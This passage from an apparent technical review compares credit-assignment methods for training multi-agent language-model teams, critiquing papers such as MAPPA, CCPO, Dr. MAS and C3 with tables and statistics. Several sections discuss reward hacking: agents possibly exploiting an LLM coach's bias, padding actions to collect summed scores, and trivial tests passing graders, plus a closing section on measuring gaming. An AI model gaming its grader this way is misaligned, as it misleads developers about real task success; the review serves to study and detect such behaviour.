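The penalties added 5.3 points on BrowseComp-Plus and 1.6 on SWE-Bench Verified, or about eight tasks on each. (The paper's text gives the first gain as 7.7%, which doesn't match its results.) Chance could easily produce the 5.3-point gap on BrowseComp-Plus, which had 150 questions, because the standard error of the difference would be about 5.7 points if the two scores were independent.

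The penalties had a much clearer effect on the behaviour they targeted. With outcome reward alone, the agent got worse at keeping to its briefs and finishing within the limit, even as its success rate rose. The penalties reversed both declines. But on the software problems, the share of branches that kept to their brief rose by 33 points while success rose by only 1.6, so keeping to the brief was apparently not what limited the agent's success.

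The results also don't show how much of the gain came from grading branches. Sun and colleagues report no runs with only one penalty at a time. The penalised agent also made about 20% more tool calls, so it may have succeeded more often partly because it did more work.

### Adding a local reward to the team's

Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Stronger-MAS*, trained pairs of agents with different roles. In the puzzle tasks, for example, one agent writes code that proposes a solution, and the other checks the code's output and decides on the moves. At turn $t$, agent $i$ receives

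$$r_{t,i} = \alpha\, r_t^{\text{team}} + r_{t,i}^{\text{loc}}$$

with α set to 1 without tuning. Programs compute both parts. In coding tasks, the team's reward is the share of reference tests that the code passes. The agent that writes code gets most of its local reward from the same tests, and the agent that writes tests is graded partly on whether a known correct program passes them. Trivial tests would meet that standard too, as they did in the coding experiment by Farquhar and colleagues, though a further score can reward tests for catching deliberately planted bugs.

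Zhao and colleagues created their version of an outcome-only arm by reducing the team's reward to success or failure and the local reward to a check of the output's format. They tested this on three tasks with an 8-billion-parameter model.

| Task | Untrained team | Success and format only | Full rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban (pushing boxes onto targets) | 16.0% | 93.0% | 96.0% |
| Sudoku on a 4×4 grid | 72.0% | 99.5% | 99.5% |
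| Plan-Path (finding a route through a grid) | 71.0% | 89.0% | 93.0% |

The untrained scores come from the paper's main results, because the table for this experiment seems to have swapped those for Sokoban and Sudoku.

The full rewards added at most 4 points. This may overstate the local part's contribution, because the full rewards also gave the team partial reward for progress, such as the share of boxes already on targets. The Plan-Path result is the most informative because 80% of the planning agent's local reward depended on whether its move lay on a shortest path to the goal, which comes close to telling the agent the answer. A grader of research reports will never have information this good, yet removing it lowered performance by only 4 points.

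On Sokoban, the choice of which outputs to compare mattered far more than the local rewards. Standard GRPO compares whole attempts, even after their histories have diverged. Zhao and colleagues' version, AT-GRPO, has an agent write four candidates from the same situation, compares them, and continues from the one with the highest reward. AT-GRPO reached 96% on Sokoban, compared with 30% for standard GRPO. On Plan-Path, standard GRPO did slightly better (96% to 93%).

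Continuing from the highest-scoring candidate is safe only if the immediate reward ranks candidates in the order of their eventual value. Zhao and colleagues assume this and prove that, if it holds, always choosing the best-scored action is optimal. The assumption is reasonable for a route through a grid, but a developer can't take it for granted for research reports, where it is roughly the condition that makes local grades safe in the first place.

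In another of their experiments, training each agent separately helped far less than training them together. On Plan-Path with a smaller model, separate training raised accuracy from 5% to 11% for one agent and 14.5% for the other, and the two combined reached only 16%. When the agents were trained together, the pair reached 96%, and swapping their roles afterwards cut this to 6%. The agents seem to have learned to work with each other, which they couldn't learn when trained separately.

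### When the grade counts for half

Puzzles have programs that can check each move, but most research sub-agents need a model as their grader. Hong, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Deep Research*, trained a system with one main agent and a separate model for its web-searching sub-agents. The main agent's reward is 90% for a correct final answer and 10% for valid format. A sub-agent's reward is

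$$R_{\text{sub}} = 0.1\,r_{\text{format}} + 0.4\,r_{\text{final}} + 0.5\,r_{\text{expert}}$$

or zero if the format is invalid. Here $r_{\text{final}}$ is the main agent's score for correctness, and $r_{\text{expert}}$ is a language model's grade for how well the sub-agent did its sub-task.

Hong and colleagues call the balance between the 0.4 and 0.5 weights crucial. They argue that too much weight on the final answer makes the gradient noisy, and that too much on the grade lets sub-agents optimise for things that don't help the team. Both concerns are reasonable, but the paper reports no runs with other weights.

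The chosen weights can easily produce the second problem. A report with a perfect grade in a failed run receives 0.6, while a report with a grade of zero in a successful run receives 0.5. In the earlier example, the team succeeded 70% of the time with the hedged style, which was graded 0.6, and 50% of the time with the confident style, which was graded 0.9. Under this formula the hedged style receives 0.68 on average and the confident style 0.75, so training would favour the confident style even though it makes the team fail more often.

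The main agent gets no reward from its sub-agents' grades, so it has no incentive to write briefs that are easy to score well on.

On three web research benchmarks, training both the main agent and the sub-agents led to higher scores than training only the main agent throughout the main stage of training. A single agent trained on the same task had the lowest training reward. This suggests that sub-agents are worth training. But no run rewarded the sub-agents for the final answer alone, so the experiments can't show whether the expert grade helped. The reported scores average three evaluations of the trained models, which reduces noise in the testing but doesn't show how much the result would vary if the training were repeated.

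*Cognitive Kernel-Pro* (2025) combines feedback differently to train the main agent, normalising the sub-goal and whole-task feedback separately before adding them. This keeps one signal from dominating because its scores are more spread out, but it could also amplify a poor grader's errors. If grades differ by only a few hundredths between attempts, dividing by their small standard deviation makes those differences as large as the ones between success and failure.

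Xu and colleagues gave every agent in their table-filling system the same advantage because they feared that agents would game branch rewards. They didn't test this by training a second team with branch rewards. They compared their team with an untrained one, other systems, and a single agent that had the same training data and tools and was allowed up to 50 turns. Their results show that a shared reward can train a team with up to ten parallel sub-agents, but not whether branch rewards would have done better or worse.

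### When one answer key grades every role

In some teams, every agent can be graded using the reference answer, without a model as judge. In *MarsRL*, Liu, Du and colleagues (2025) trained a system for maths problems in which a solver writes a solution, a verifier looks for errors, and a corrector revises the solution if the verifier reports any. The solver and the corrector each get a positive reward if their own solution matches the reference answer and a negative one otherwise. The verifier gets a positive reward if its verdict is right.

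They argue against a shared reward with an example in which the solver is right, the verifier wrongly reports an error, and the corrector still returns a correct solution. A shared reward would reinforce the verifier's false alarm, whereas a separate reward for the verifier penalises it.

The abstract reports that accuracy on AIME 2025, a set of contest problems, rose from 86.5% to 93.3%. This compares the untrained solver working alone with the whole trained system. The full results allow a fairer comparison:

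| Benchmark | Solver alone, before | Solver alone, after | Whole system, before | Whole system, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 86.5% | 91.1% | 85.6% | 93.3% |
| BeyondAIME | 64.9% | 70.2% | 63.3% | 73.8% |

Before training, the verifier and the corrector made the answers slightly worse. After training, they added 2.2 points on AIME 2025 and 3.6 on BeyondAIME, a harder set. Liu and colleagues evaluated each system 32 times, so test noise is unlikely to explain the change. But more than half of the whole system's gain on AIME, and about half on BeyondAIME, came from a better solver, which was trained with an ordinary outcome reward for its own answer. The main results include no team trained on a shared reward, so the size of the problem in their example remains unknown.

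The verifier's grade also differs a little from what the team needs. It penalizes false alarms and missed errors equally, but a false alarm only sends a good solution to the corrector, which may leave it alone, while a missed error ends the process with a wrong answer. Liu and colleagues reduced this problem by giving the verifier mostly wrong solutions to check during training. It got better at finding errors, and the system did better than when they chose cases at random. The verifier also loses reward when it correctly objects to faulty reasoning that reaches the right answer.

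Separate rewards also let the training code use each output as soon as the agent finishes writing it. Otherwise, the code would have to wait for the whole attempt, which can pass through five agents and reach 320,000 tokens.

This method depends on every agent working on the whole problem. When an orchestrator sends ten sub-agents to research different companies, there may be a reference answer for the final table of results, and possibly for each cell, but there won't be one for a sub-agent's judgement about which sources to trust.

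### MAPPA: a coach that scores every action

Li, Ren and Yan (2026), in *Scaling Multiagent Systems with Process Rewards*, relied most heavily on a model's judgement. In their method, MAPPA, a stronger language model called the coach scores every action of every agent from 0 to 10. The coach reads the agent's role, its input, what it wrote, and the output of any code it ran. They tested MAPPA on maths problems and data-science tasks, each with three agents that work in sequence and have separate weights.

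The training code rescales the coach's scores to between 0 and 1 and subtracts a small penalty for drifting away from the original model. An action's advantage, before normalisation, is the sum of its own reward and the rewards that follow it:

$$A_t = \sum_{\tau \ge t} r_\tau$$

This sum covers only later actions by the same agent in the same run, so a good final answer from the last agent adds nothing to the first agent's reward. The coach receives the correct answer or the accuracy of the predictions only when it scores the last agent's last action. The earlier agents train only on the coach's grades for their own actions, which depend on whether the work looks helpful.

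Adding up the scores rewards extra actions, as it rewarded extra steps in the single models that Cheng and colleagues trained. Three actions scored 0.5 each total 1.5, which is more than one action scored 0.9. In the maths experiment, the larger model learned to run code much more often, which Li and colleagues interpret as more effective use of tools. The increase could also be partly due to adding up the scores, because running code gives the agent an opportunity for another scored action.

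The coach's instructions explain how to assign blame. In the data-science system, a Data Engineer prepares the data, a Modeler trains a predictive model, and an Analyst makes predictions with it. If the Analyst's code crashes because a file of test data is missing, the coach checks which files the earlier agents saved. The Data Engineer should have made the missing file, so the coach gives it a low score. This is better than a shared reward, which would penalise the Modeler just as much. The Analyst also gets a low score, since the scoring guide suggests 2 or 3 out of 10 for code that crashed because of an earlier agent's failure.

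A missing file is an easy case because the coach can detect it. In the carmaker example, every file would be present and every figure correct, so a coach that read one report at a time would find no error in any of them.

Some of the coach's published evaluations show how much it rewards good effort. One problem-solving agent correctly saw that the diagonals of a rectangle inscribed in a circle are diameters, then wrongly assumed that they must be perpendicular. It tested this, found it false, gave up the whole idea and got stuck. The coach praised the self-correction and gave it 0.8 out of 1. In another run, a Data Engineer's code discarded the features it had just created. The coach called this a critical flaw but still gave the work 0.6. Such scores let agents learn from failed runs, but they also reward work that didn't help the team.

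### MAPPA's results on maths

For maths, Li and colleagues trained on 512 AIME problems, with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the coach. They tested on 30 new AIME problems and 32 from AMC, an easier contest, with four attempts at each.

| Model | Test | Before training | Best checkpoint | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | AMC | 60.9% | 78.1% | 17.2 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | AIME | 24.2% | 29.2% | 5.0 |
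| Qwen3-4B | AMC | 78.1% | 85.9% | 7.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | AIME | 49.2% | 66.7% | 17.5 |

Each result comes from a single training run and reports the checkpoint that scored best on that test, which Li and colleagues acknowledge may make the results look too good. They evaluated the system every four updates in a run of about 106 updates, so each reported score is the best of about 26. If sampling noise gave each evaluation a standard error of 3 points, the best of 26 would exceed the true accuracy by about 6 points on average, even without any learning. Choosing the best checkpoint could therefore account for the whole 5-point gain, but it is very unlikely to account for a gain of 17 points.

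The gains were smaller when each agent saw only the previous agent's output, without the original problem. Qwen3-4B then gained 3.9 points on AMC and 5.8 on AIME. This setup is closer to that of a sub-agent working from a brief, although a brief is usually better than another agent's raw output.

The main results don't include a team trained on the final answer alone. This comparison would have been easy to add for maths, because AIME answers are whole numbers that a program can check. Reinforcement learning on such answers often improves small models a good deal. The coach may also have passed on some of its own ability, because a stronger model that recognises good reasoning can teach things that a right-or-wrong score can't. That benefit would shrink or disappear for a developer whose agents are already as capable as the best available coach.

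### MAPPA's data-science runs

The data-science experiment comes closest to showing local grades and team success moving apart. Li and colleagues trained on 64 tasks and tested on six others. Four were classification tasks, such as predicting whether a patient will have a stroke, and two were regression tasks, which ask for a number such as a price. The 24 test samples gave these results, with the coach's average grade for each agent below:

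| Measure | Epoch 0 | Epoch 11 | Epoch 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful samples | 12 of 24 | 16 of 24 | 14 of 24 |
| Classification | 7 of 16 | 9 of 16 | 7 of 16 |
| Regression | 5 of 8 | 7 of 8 | 7 of 8 |
| Data Engineer's grade | 5.43 | 5.09 | 5.60 |
| Modeler's grade | 4.55 | 5.28 | 5.10 |
| Analyst's grade | 5.56 | 7.24 | 7.17 |

The team's success rate was highest at the epoch 11 checkpoint, with 16 successes. By epoch 21, the team had 14 successes, but the Data Engineer's grade had risen by half a point. The other two agents' grades fell slightly, as they should if they track the team's success.

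The coach gave higher grades on regression tasks, and Li and colleagues suspect that the agents learned to exploit this preference. For the Data Engineer, the gap in grades between the two kinds of task grew from 1.15 points at the start to 1.40 and then 1.67. Regression predictions also kept improving after epoch 11, and their typical error fell from 9.5% to 8.0% of the range.

The scoring guide may explain part of the preference. It caps the Analyst's grade according to how good the predictions are. A classifier that guesses at random gets at most 3 out of 10. On a regression task, always predicting the average gives an error of about 29% of the range if the true values are spread evenly, which allows a grade of up to 6. If the values follow a bell curve that spans six standard deviations, the error is about 17% and the cap is 8.

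But the higher grades may also have been deserved. The team succeeded more often on regression tasks at all three checkpoints, and the difference in success rates grew from 19 to 31 to 44 percentage points, so the gap in grades would probably have widened even with a fair coach.

It is also unclear how the agents could have exploited the preference, because they don't choose their tasks. If the coach adds a point to every regression grade, the agents get it whatever they do. The extra point then acts like a badly chosen baseline, which makes training noisier but doesn't change which behavior it rewards on average. To exploit the preference, an agent would have to do something like treat a classification task as regression, and Li and colleagues don't report that.

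More worryingly, the published averages suggest that the coach gave the Data Engineer its lowest grades on classification tasks when the team did best on them. A preference for regression can't explain this. The Data Engineer's average grade on these tasks works out at 5.05, 4.62 and 5.04 at the three checkpoints, while the team had 7, 9 and 7 classification successes. This calculation assumes that the coach's grades and its regression gap both come from the same 24 samples.

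These results rest on very few samples. The rise from 12 to 16 successes is 16.7 percentage points, and its standard error would be about 14 points if the samples were independent. They aren't, because they come from only six tasks. The later fall is only two samples. The results are consistent with agents learning to raise the coach's scores without doing the tasks better, but also with ordinary overfitting or chance. Li and colleagues warn that the coach's scores may improve while the team's success stagnates or declines. To catch this, they recommend tracking simple measures of behaviour, such as response length and how often agents use tools.

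They also propose a remedy but haven't tested it. The coach would start from the final result and work backwards through the agents, estimating how much of the result each agent's work explains and passing the unexplained part to the agent before it. Each agent's reward would combine its share of the result with the coach's ordinary grade. A Data Engineer whose tidy work made no difference to the result would get little or no share of it, but would still receive the ordinary grade.

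### Speed and final performance

In the two comparisons with a nearly outcome-only arm, most of the improvement came without local grades. In the experiment by Sun and colleagues, outcome reward alone produced 14.7 of the 20 points gained on BrowseComp-Plus and 7.2 of the 8.8 gained on SWE-Bench Verified. In the experiment by Zhao and colleagues, success and format checks produced 77 of the 80 points gained on Sokoban and 18 of the 22 gained on Plan-Path. The extra rewards never lowered the final score, but the researchers were reporting results for their own methods, and nobody repeated the training.

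There is even less evidence about learning speed. Zhao and colleagues write that their detailed rewards accelerate learning, but they compare only final accuracy. Training stopped after 50 updates in one study and 150 in the other, so the small advantage of the extra rewards might reflect faster learning and disappear with longer training. Li and colleagues point out that a coach gives several scores per run, while an outcome reward gives one. The extra scores help only if they carry information about what makes the team succeed, and Li and colleagues' data-science results leave that in doubt.

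These experiments also provide little evidence about large parallel teams, where the theoretical case for branch rewards is strongest. Most of the teams had two or three roles, and the agents usually read each other's work. With ten parallel sub-agents, a good branch reward might help more than the small gains here suggest, but a flawed grader would probably do more harm too.

The obvious experiment is to train a system like the one Xu and colleagues built, with and without local grades. Judging by the compute their run used, five runs of each arm would take about 30,000 GPU-hours, not counting the grader. A large AI company could run that, but most university groups could not, which may be why the published comparisons are so small.

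## Training experiments that credit each branch for its effect on the result

Counterfactual credit avoids the main weakness of a local grade, because a sub-agent can't earn it with work that looks good but leaves the final score unchanged. But it is hard to estimate for language models, because COMA averages over every possible action and a language model can write far too many different reports for that. Researchers therefore change one contribution to a run and see how the result changes.

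### Deleting, resampling and replaying

The simplest way to estimate a message's effect on the result is to delete it and let the later agents continue without it. The training code can instead replace it with a new message from the same agent, but that message may be unusually good or bad, and the later agents may do better or worse with it by chance. A more careful method replays the run from just before the message, trying several alternative messages and several continuations of each.

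In a chain of $K$ agents that write one message each, a change to agent $i$'s message means that the $K-i$ agents after it have to write theirs again. Deleting every message in turn therefore takes $K(K-1)/2$ extra messages. With $n$ alternatives per agent and $c$ continuations of each, the total is

$$nK + nc\,\frac{K(K-1)}{2}$$

The table shows the number of extra generations for one run. In the last column, the orchestrator delegates once and then writes the answer, and only the sub-agents receive credit.

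| Method | Chain of 2 | Chain of 10 | Orchestrator with 9 parallel sub-agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete each message | 1 | 45 | 9 |
| One fresh message per agent | 3 | 55 | 18 |
| Four alternatives, four continuations each | 24 | 760 | 180 |

Parallel teams need fewer generations because the sub-agents don't read each other's reports, so after a deletion only the orchestrator has to write again. Resampling takes more work than the table suggests, since a new branch may need dozens of searches. Zhang notes in the survey of orchestration traces that the work of replaying individual messages grows with both the length of the run and the number of messages.

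### CCPO: a Thinker and a Solver

Li, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-agent Collaboration*, tested deletion in a team of two. A Thinker reads a maths problem and writes some reasoning. A Solver reads the problem and the reasoning, then writes the answer. For each problem, the pair makes four attempts, and the Solver also makes four attempts without the Thinker. The Thinker's credit in attempt $j$ is

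$$\Delta_j = R_{\text{joint},j} - R_{\text{solo},j}$$

If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, the Thinker gets +1 when the pair succeeds and the Solver alone fails, and −1 when the pair fails and the Solver alone succeeds. When both succeed, it gets 0, so it isn't rewarded for problems the Solver would have solved anyway. The extra attempts raise the number of messages per problem from 8 to 12.

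Only the Thinker trains on a comparison of results with and without it, because removing the Solver would leave no answer. The Solver trains on a mixture of the joint and solo results, with more weight on the joint result if the Thinker has been helpful so far.

Li, Tian and colleagues trained four models on 7,500 problems from MATH and compared the method, called CCPO, with a shared reward. Each cell gives accuracy with the shared reward, then with CCPO.

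| Model | MATH500 | AMC23 | Gaokao2023 | MinervaMath |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 60.0% → 61.0% | 20.0% → 35.0% | 43.9% → 41.6% | 13.6% → 14.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 51.8% → 53.4% | 25.0% → 35.0% | 38.7% → 39.5% | 16.5% → 20.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 75.4% → 77.6% | 57.5% → 45.0% | 57.7% → 59.7% | 24.6% → 26.1% |
| Qwen3-4B base | 78.0% → 79.4% | 42.5% → 52.5% | 58.7% → 57.4% | 26.8% → 27.9% |

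CCPO did better than the shared reward in 13 of 18 comparisons. The 18 include two AIME results, both of which favoured the shared reward. The large differences on AMC23 are weak evidence because the test has only 40 problems. CCPO did better in every MATH500 comparison, but the gains were 5 to 11 problems out of 500, and each comes from a single training run.

CCPO's advantage over the shared reward was weaker with GSPO, a relative of GRPO, where it did better in 7 of 15 comparisons, tied in 3 and did worse in 5. SEPO, a method from the same paper that takes less compute, did about as well (6 better, 6 tied, 3 worse). It has the two agents rate themselves and each other, and uses the ratings to slightly adjust a reward for the correct answer.

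Li, Tian and colleagues state that the comparisons don't match compute, because CCPO needs extra attempts, and that readers should treat small differences with caution. They also checked whether the trained Solvers used the Thinker's reasoning. Without it, accuracy on MATH500 fell by 4.6 points for the smallest model and by about 1.5 points for two others, so these Solvers were not ignoring the Thinker. They don't report this test for the teams trained on a shared reward, so it remains unclear whether CCPO made the Thinkers more useful.

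### Why removal may add little here

After computing the Thinker's credit, the training code normalises it over the four attempts, as GRPO does. This cancels most of what the removal added.

The solo attempts never see the Thinker's reasoning, so they are four independent tries at the same problem. If they all succeed or all fail, subtracting their scores shifts the four credits equally, and subtracting the group average removes the shift. The Thinker then gets exactly the advantages it would get from a shared reward. If the solo results differ, they add luck:

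| Attempt | Pair | Solver alone | Credit | Advantage, CCPO | Advantage, shared reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | right | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| 2 | right | wrong | +1 | +1.41 | +1 |
| 3 | wrong | right | −1 | −1.41 | −1 |
| 4 | wrong | wrong | 0 | 0 | −1 |

In attempts 1 and 2, the Thinker's reasoning led to a right answer. Attempt 2 gets all the credit only because an unrelated solo attempt happened to fail. (The table leaves out a rescaling step, which changes nothing when the Thinker's average contribution is zero and little when it is small.)

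CCPO therefore updates the Thinker in nearly the same average direction as a shared reward would, but with more noise. Li, Tian and colleagues prove that removal lowers the noise under certain conditions, but their proof compares it with a shared reward that has no baseline, whereas GRPO already subtracts the group average. If the gains on MATH500 are real, they may come from the Solver's mixed signal or from the rescaling. The paper has no ablation separating these effects from that of the Thinker's credit.

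### Dr. MAS: better normalisation with a shared reward

Feng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Dr. MAS*, obtained gains of similar size without any counterfactual credit. Every agent keeps the shared outcome reward, but the training code compares agent $k$ only with its own record:

$$A_{i,k} = \frac{R_i - \mu_k}{\sigma_k}$$

Here $\mu_k$ and $\sigma_k$ are the mean and standard deviation of the reward over the steps in which agent $k$ acted. This matters when a team calls some agents more often than others. Suppose a team makes five attempts at a question. It skips the search agent in two attempts and succeeds in both. It calls the search agent once in each of the other three and succeeds in one. The overall average is 0.6. Under plain GRPO, the search agent gets +0.82 for its success and −1.22 for each failure, so on balance training strongly discourages whatever it writes. Under Dr. MAS,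 it gets +1.41 for its success and −0.71 for each failure, which adds up to zero. The search agent then learns which of its own searches worked best, and isn't penalized for being called in the harder attempts.

Feng and colleagues trained a solver and a verifier on maths, and a team of three on search questions, where a verifier decides whether to call a search agent or an answer agent. The table shows accuracy averaged over several benchmarks, with 16 samples per question.

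| Task and model | Agents' weights | GRPO | Dr. MAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, Qwen3-4B | shared | 56.8% | 59.0% |
| Maths, Qwen3-4B | separate | 57.5% | 61.1% |
| Maths, Qwen3-8B | shared | 57.8% | 62.3% |
| Maths, Qwen3-8B | separate | 58.1% | 60.7% |
| Search, Qwen2.5-3B | shared | 34.8% | 36.7% |
| Search, Qwen2.5-3B | separate | 34.5% | 36.9% |
| Search, Qwen2.5-7B | shared | 41.5% | 42.5% |
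| Search, Qwen2.5-7B | separate | 28.0% | 43.8% |

The 15.2% gain on search reported in the abstract is relative, and most of it comes from the last row. In that run, the team trained with plain GRPO learned to stop calling the search agent. Accuracy was 28.0% with plain GRPO, 39.1% with each agent's own mean, 42.9% with each agent's own standard deviation, and 43.8% with both.

On MATH500 alone, Dr. MAS's normalisation added between 0.2 and 2.8 points, about as much as CCPO did. But this particular fix can't explain CCPO's results, because CCPO's Thinker and Solver each write once per attempt. Each agent's average therefore equals the group's average, which makes Dr. MAS the same as plain GRPO.

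It would matter much more in an orchestrated system that calls sub-agents as needed. A developer who compared counterfactual credit with plain GRPO there could think better credit had improved the results when the gain came from fixing a bad baseline. A fair test would compare counterfactual credit with Dr. MAS, which none of the papers in this section does. Feng and colleagues don't claim to have solved credit assignment, and in the carmaker example their method would still penalise both sub-agents for the orchestrator's vague brief.

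### C3: replaying a run with a different message

*The Trace Is the State* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) presents C3, a method that credits individual messages. C3 returns to the moment before a message, samples several alternatives from the same agent, and lets the rest of the team finish the run from each. An alternative's credit is its average score minus the average score of the other alternatives.

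The replay is accurate only if the system can restore everything that affects what happens next. It must have each tool's output on record or be able to draw it again from the same distribution. The maths tasks meet this condition because every agent's input comes from recorded text. A team of research agents that browses the live web would need to save every page it might read, including pages it would reach only after an alternative report.

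Chen, Sun and colleagues object that CCPO measures the value of an agent's presence, while training requires the value of its message. They prove that deleting the agent to measure credit shifts the credit of every alternative message at a given point by the same amount. The shift doesn't change how those messages rank, but it distorts comparisons between agents, and more runs don't reduce it.

They trained a pair of agents, both based on Qwen3-4B. A Reasoner writes a plan, and an Actor writes the solution. C3 samples two plans and four solutions for each. Suppose three of the solutions from plan A are right, and one of the solutions from plan B:

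| | Credit under C3 |
|---|---|
| Plan A | +0.50 |
| Plan B | −0.50 |
| Right solution from plan A | +0.33 |
| Wrong solution from plan A | −1.00 |
| Right solution from plan B | +1.00 |
| Wrong solution from plan B | −0.33 |

The Actor gets more credit for reaching a correct solution from a bad plan than from a good one. A shared reward would be the same for every correct solution, so it would reinforce plan B in the run where the Actor succeeded despite it.

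The comparison used MAGRPO, which normalises a shared reward within the group, and MAPPO, which uses a learned critic to predict the reward. Accuracy is averaged over five training runs.

| Benchmark | Critic | Shared reward | C3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 69.3% | 74.5% | 82.8% |
| AIME 2025 | 3.3% | 5.3% | 8.0% |
| CMATH | 95.3% | 96.1% | 96.3% |
| GSM8K | 92.9% | 93.4% | 93.4% |

The gain of 8.3 points on MATH500 is the strongest result for counterfactual credit in these experiments. It varies little between training runs, and it doesn't depend on extra compute. Each method had eight graded solutions per problem, and C3 generated 10 messages for them instead of 16 because four solutions shared each plan.

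However, the size of the gain may not carry over to other settings. Solutions were limited to 512 tokens, which is tight for competition maths, so the agents may have improved partly by learning to finish within the limit. With a limit of 2,048 tokens and a different set of four benchmarks, C3 improved on the starting model by 2.3 points on average, compared with 1.2 for the critic. The shared-reward run became unstable late in training, and each method was trained only once.

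Some of the gain may also come from how C3 groups solutions. The Actor is the last agent, so its C3 credit comes only from comparing solutions to the same problem that follow the same plan. Zhao and colleagues found that, on one puzzle, comparing outputs from the same situation mattered far more than their local rewards did. C3's result is good evidence for the whole method, but it doesn't show how much the Reasoner's credit contributed.

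### Weak signals in longer chains

Chen, Sun and colleagues also measured how reliable the credit is in larger teams, without training them. They took four alternatives for a team's opening message, continued each four times, and split the continuations in half. Reliability is 1 if both halves rank the alternatives in the same order, and about 0 if the two rankings are unrelated.

| Team | Reliability |
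|---|---|
| 2-agent chain | 0.64 |
| 3-agent chain | 0.16 |
| 4-turn workflow | 0.46 |
| Planner, two parallel solvers and an integrator | 0.28 |
| 5-agent chain | 0.15 |
| 10-agent chain | 0.01 |

Team size is not the only cause, since the four-turn workflow did better than the three-agent chain. What matters most is how much the opening message affects the result. If the return has variance $\sigma^2$ once the message is fixed, the noise in one credit estimate has variance

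$$\frac{\sigma^2}{c}\cdot\frac{n}{n-1}$$

The number of agents doesn't appear in this formula. But in the ten-agent chain, the first agent's message hardly changed the team's chance of success. The variance between the alternatives' true values was 0.003, compared with 0.077 in the two-agent chain.

At those figures, matching the two-agent chain's reliability would take more than 100 continuations per alternative. With four alternatives and nine later agents, crediting one agent on one problem would take about 4,000 messages. With a fixed budget, adding agents leaves fewer attempts for each. For example, eight attempts spread over five agents are too few to give every agent two alternatives to compare.

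A learned critic needs no continuations when it scores a message, but it was much less accurate than C3. C3's ranking correlated at 0.69 with a reference estimate from 16 continuations per alternative, while the critic's correlated at 0.29. Two such reference estimates correlated with each other at only 0.73, so C3, using four continuations, was near the practical limit. Training the critic on four times as much data didn't close the gap.

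CCPO and C3 were each used to train only two agents. Ben-Gal and Tong's removal estimate worked in a team of nine, but those agents never read each other's work. The planner team is the closest to an orchestrated system, but its score of 0.28 covers only credit for the opening plan, so it doesn't show how well replay would rank the parallel solvers' messages.

### COLLATOR: changing one field of a plan

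Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *COLLATOR*, apply the same idea to the orchestrator. The orchestrator writes a plan that lists the agents and specifies each one's duty, its model size and which earlier agents' output it will read. The agents that carry out the plan stay frozen. During training, the system changes one field of the plan and runs the plan again. The system can remove one link between agents, replace a specific duty with a generic one, or give an agent a smaller model.

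Training compares the rewards of the original and changed plans, then makes the text of that field from the higher-reward plan more likely than the other version. The method adds this signal to ordinary GRPO on whole plans. It takes less computation than replaying every decision, because each plan gets at most one change and the system reuses the output of any agent whose input stays the same.

| Benchmark | Accuracy, GRPO | Accuracy, with plan changes | Change in worker tokens |
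|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 83.1% | 84.3% | −15.5% |
| GSM8K | 93.4% | 94.3% | −10.2% |
| AQuA | 85.4% | 86.2% | −31.7% |

The accuracy gains are small (on AQuA the difference is two questions), and training used 21.6% more tokens. The paper reports no GRPO run with the same extra tokens. The reduction in worker tokens is larger, which makes sense because the reward includes a bonus for low token use, so a change that keeps the answer right and makes the plan use fewer tokens counts as an improvement.

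The method is also sensitive to the weight on the counterfactual signal. Doubling that weight from 0.05 to 0.10 lowered accuracy to 78.4%, 87.3% and 77.6%, well below GRPO alone.

All three kinds of change make a plan simpler, so they can show that a part is unnecessary but not that something is missing. In the carmaker example, the system might replace the duty "find carmaker B's sales" with a more generic one, but it would not try "find carmaker B's worldwide sales", which would fix the error. The orchestrator could still learn to name a market through GRPO if some of its sampled plans already do.

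### What one replacement at a time misses

C3 can also go wrong on the carmaker example. Suppose C3 keeps A's worldwide figure and samples four new reports for B, two worldwide and two domestic. The worldwide reports lead to the right answer and get +0.67, while the domestic ones get −0.67. C3 then keeps B's original domestic figure and samples four reports for A, and the domestic reports get +0.67. The run therefore trains A to report domestic sales and B to report worldwide sales, and if both switched completely, their figures still wouldn't match.

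Over many runs, the credits do point in a useful direction. If each sub-agent reports worldwide sales with probability $p$, and otherwise domestic sales, the figures match with probability

$$p^2 + (1-p)^2$$

When $p$ is 0.6, a small increase in $p$ raises this probability, so training on average favours worldwide sales and a common habit can develop. When $p$ is exactly 0.5, the average update is zero and only chance can break the tie. Crediting the orchestrator's brief as well would be more direct, but both branches would have to run again for each alternative brief.

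A different problem is that two correct branches that find the same fact each get zero credit. Li, Tian and colleagues treat this as an advantage, arguing that an agent that adds nothing shouldn't be reinforced. They concede that removing one role at a time isn't a full Shapley estimate and can be biased when agents interact in complicated ways.

During training, the zero credit given to duplicated branches is partly self-correcting. If each of two branches is right 80% of the time, one branch's result affects the score in the 20% of runs where the other is wrong, and more often if the other gets worse. But each branch then learns from only about one run in five, even though the system runs the replay every time.

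Shapley credit would avoid the zeros. *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) introduces SHARP, a training method that, according to Chen, Sun and colleagues, assigns credit by Shapley values. For a large team, however, these values would have to be estimated by sampling. The calculation can also over-reward duplicated work if it represents an agent's absence by deleting the agent, as in the earlier example with two branches.

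## Experiments that measure gaming directly

A team's success rate can't show by itself whether the agents are gaming their grader, because success can also stall when the tasks are too hard. MAPPA's data-science runs, for example, left open whether the agents exploited the coach's preference for regression tasks. A better design is to train the agents on a score from an imperfect grader and log a second, more accurate score. The agents never train on the second score, so they can't learn its weaknesses.

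The gap is the training score minus the accurate score. A gap alone doesn't prove gaming, because a grader that adds 0.2 to every score produces a gap of 0.2 before training starts. That bonus is harmless, since the baseline in the advantage cancels it. Better evidence is a training score that rises while performance on the intended task falls, which *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) describes as the signature of reward hacking. Researchers need both scores from before training to see this. Training a second model on the accurate score also helps, because it shows how much the first could have learned.

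### Padding, measured with an exact score

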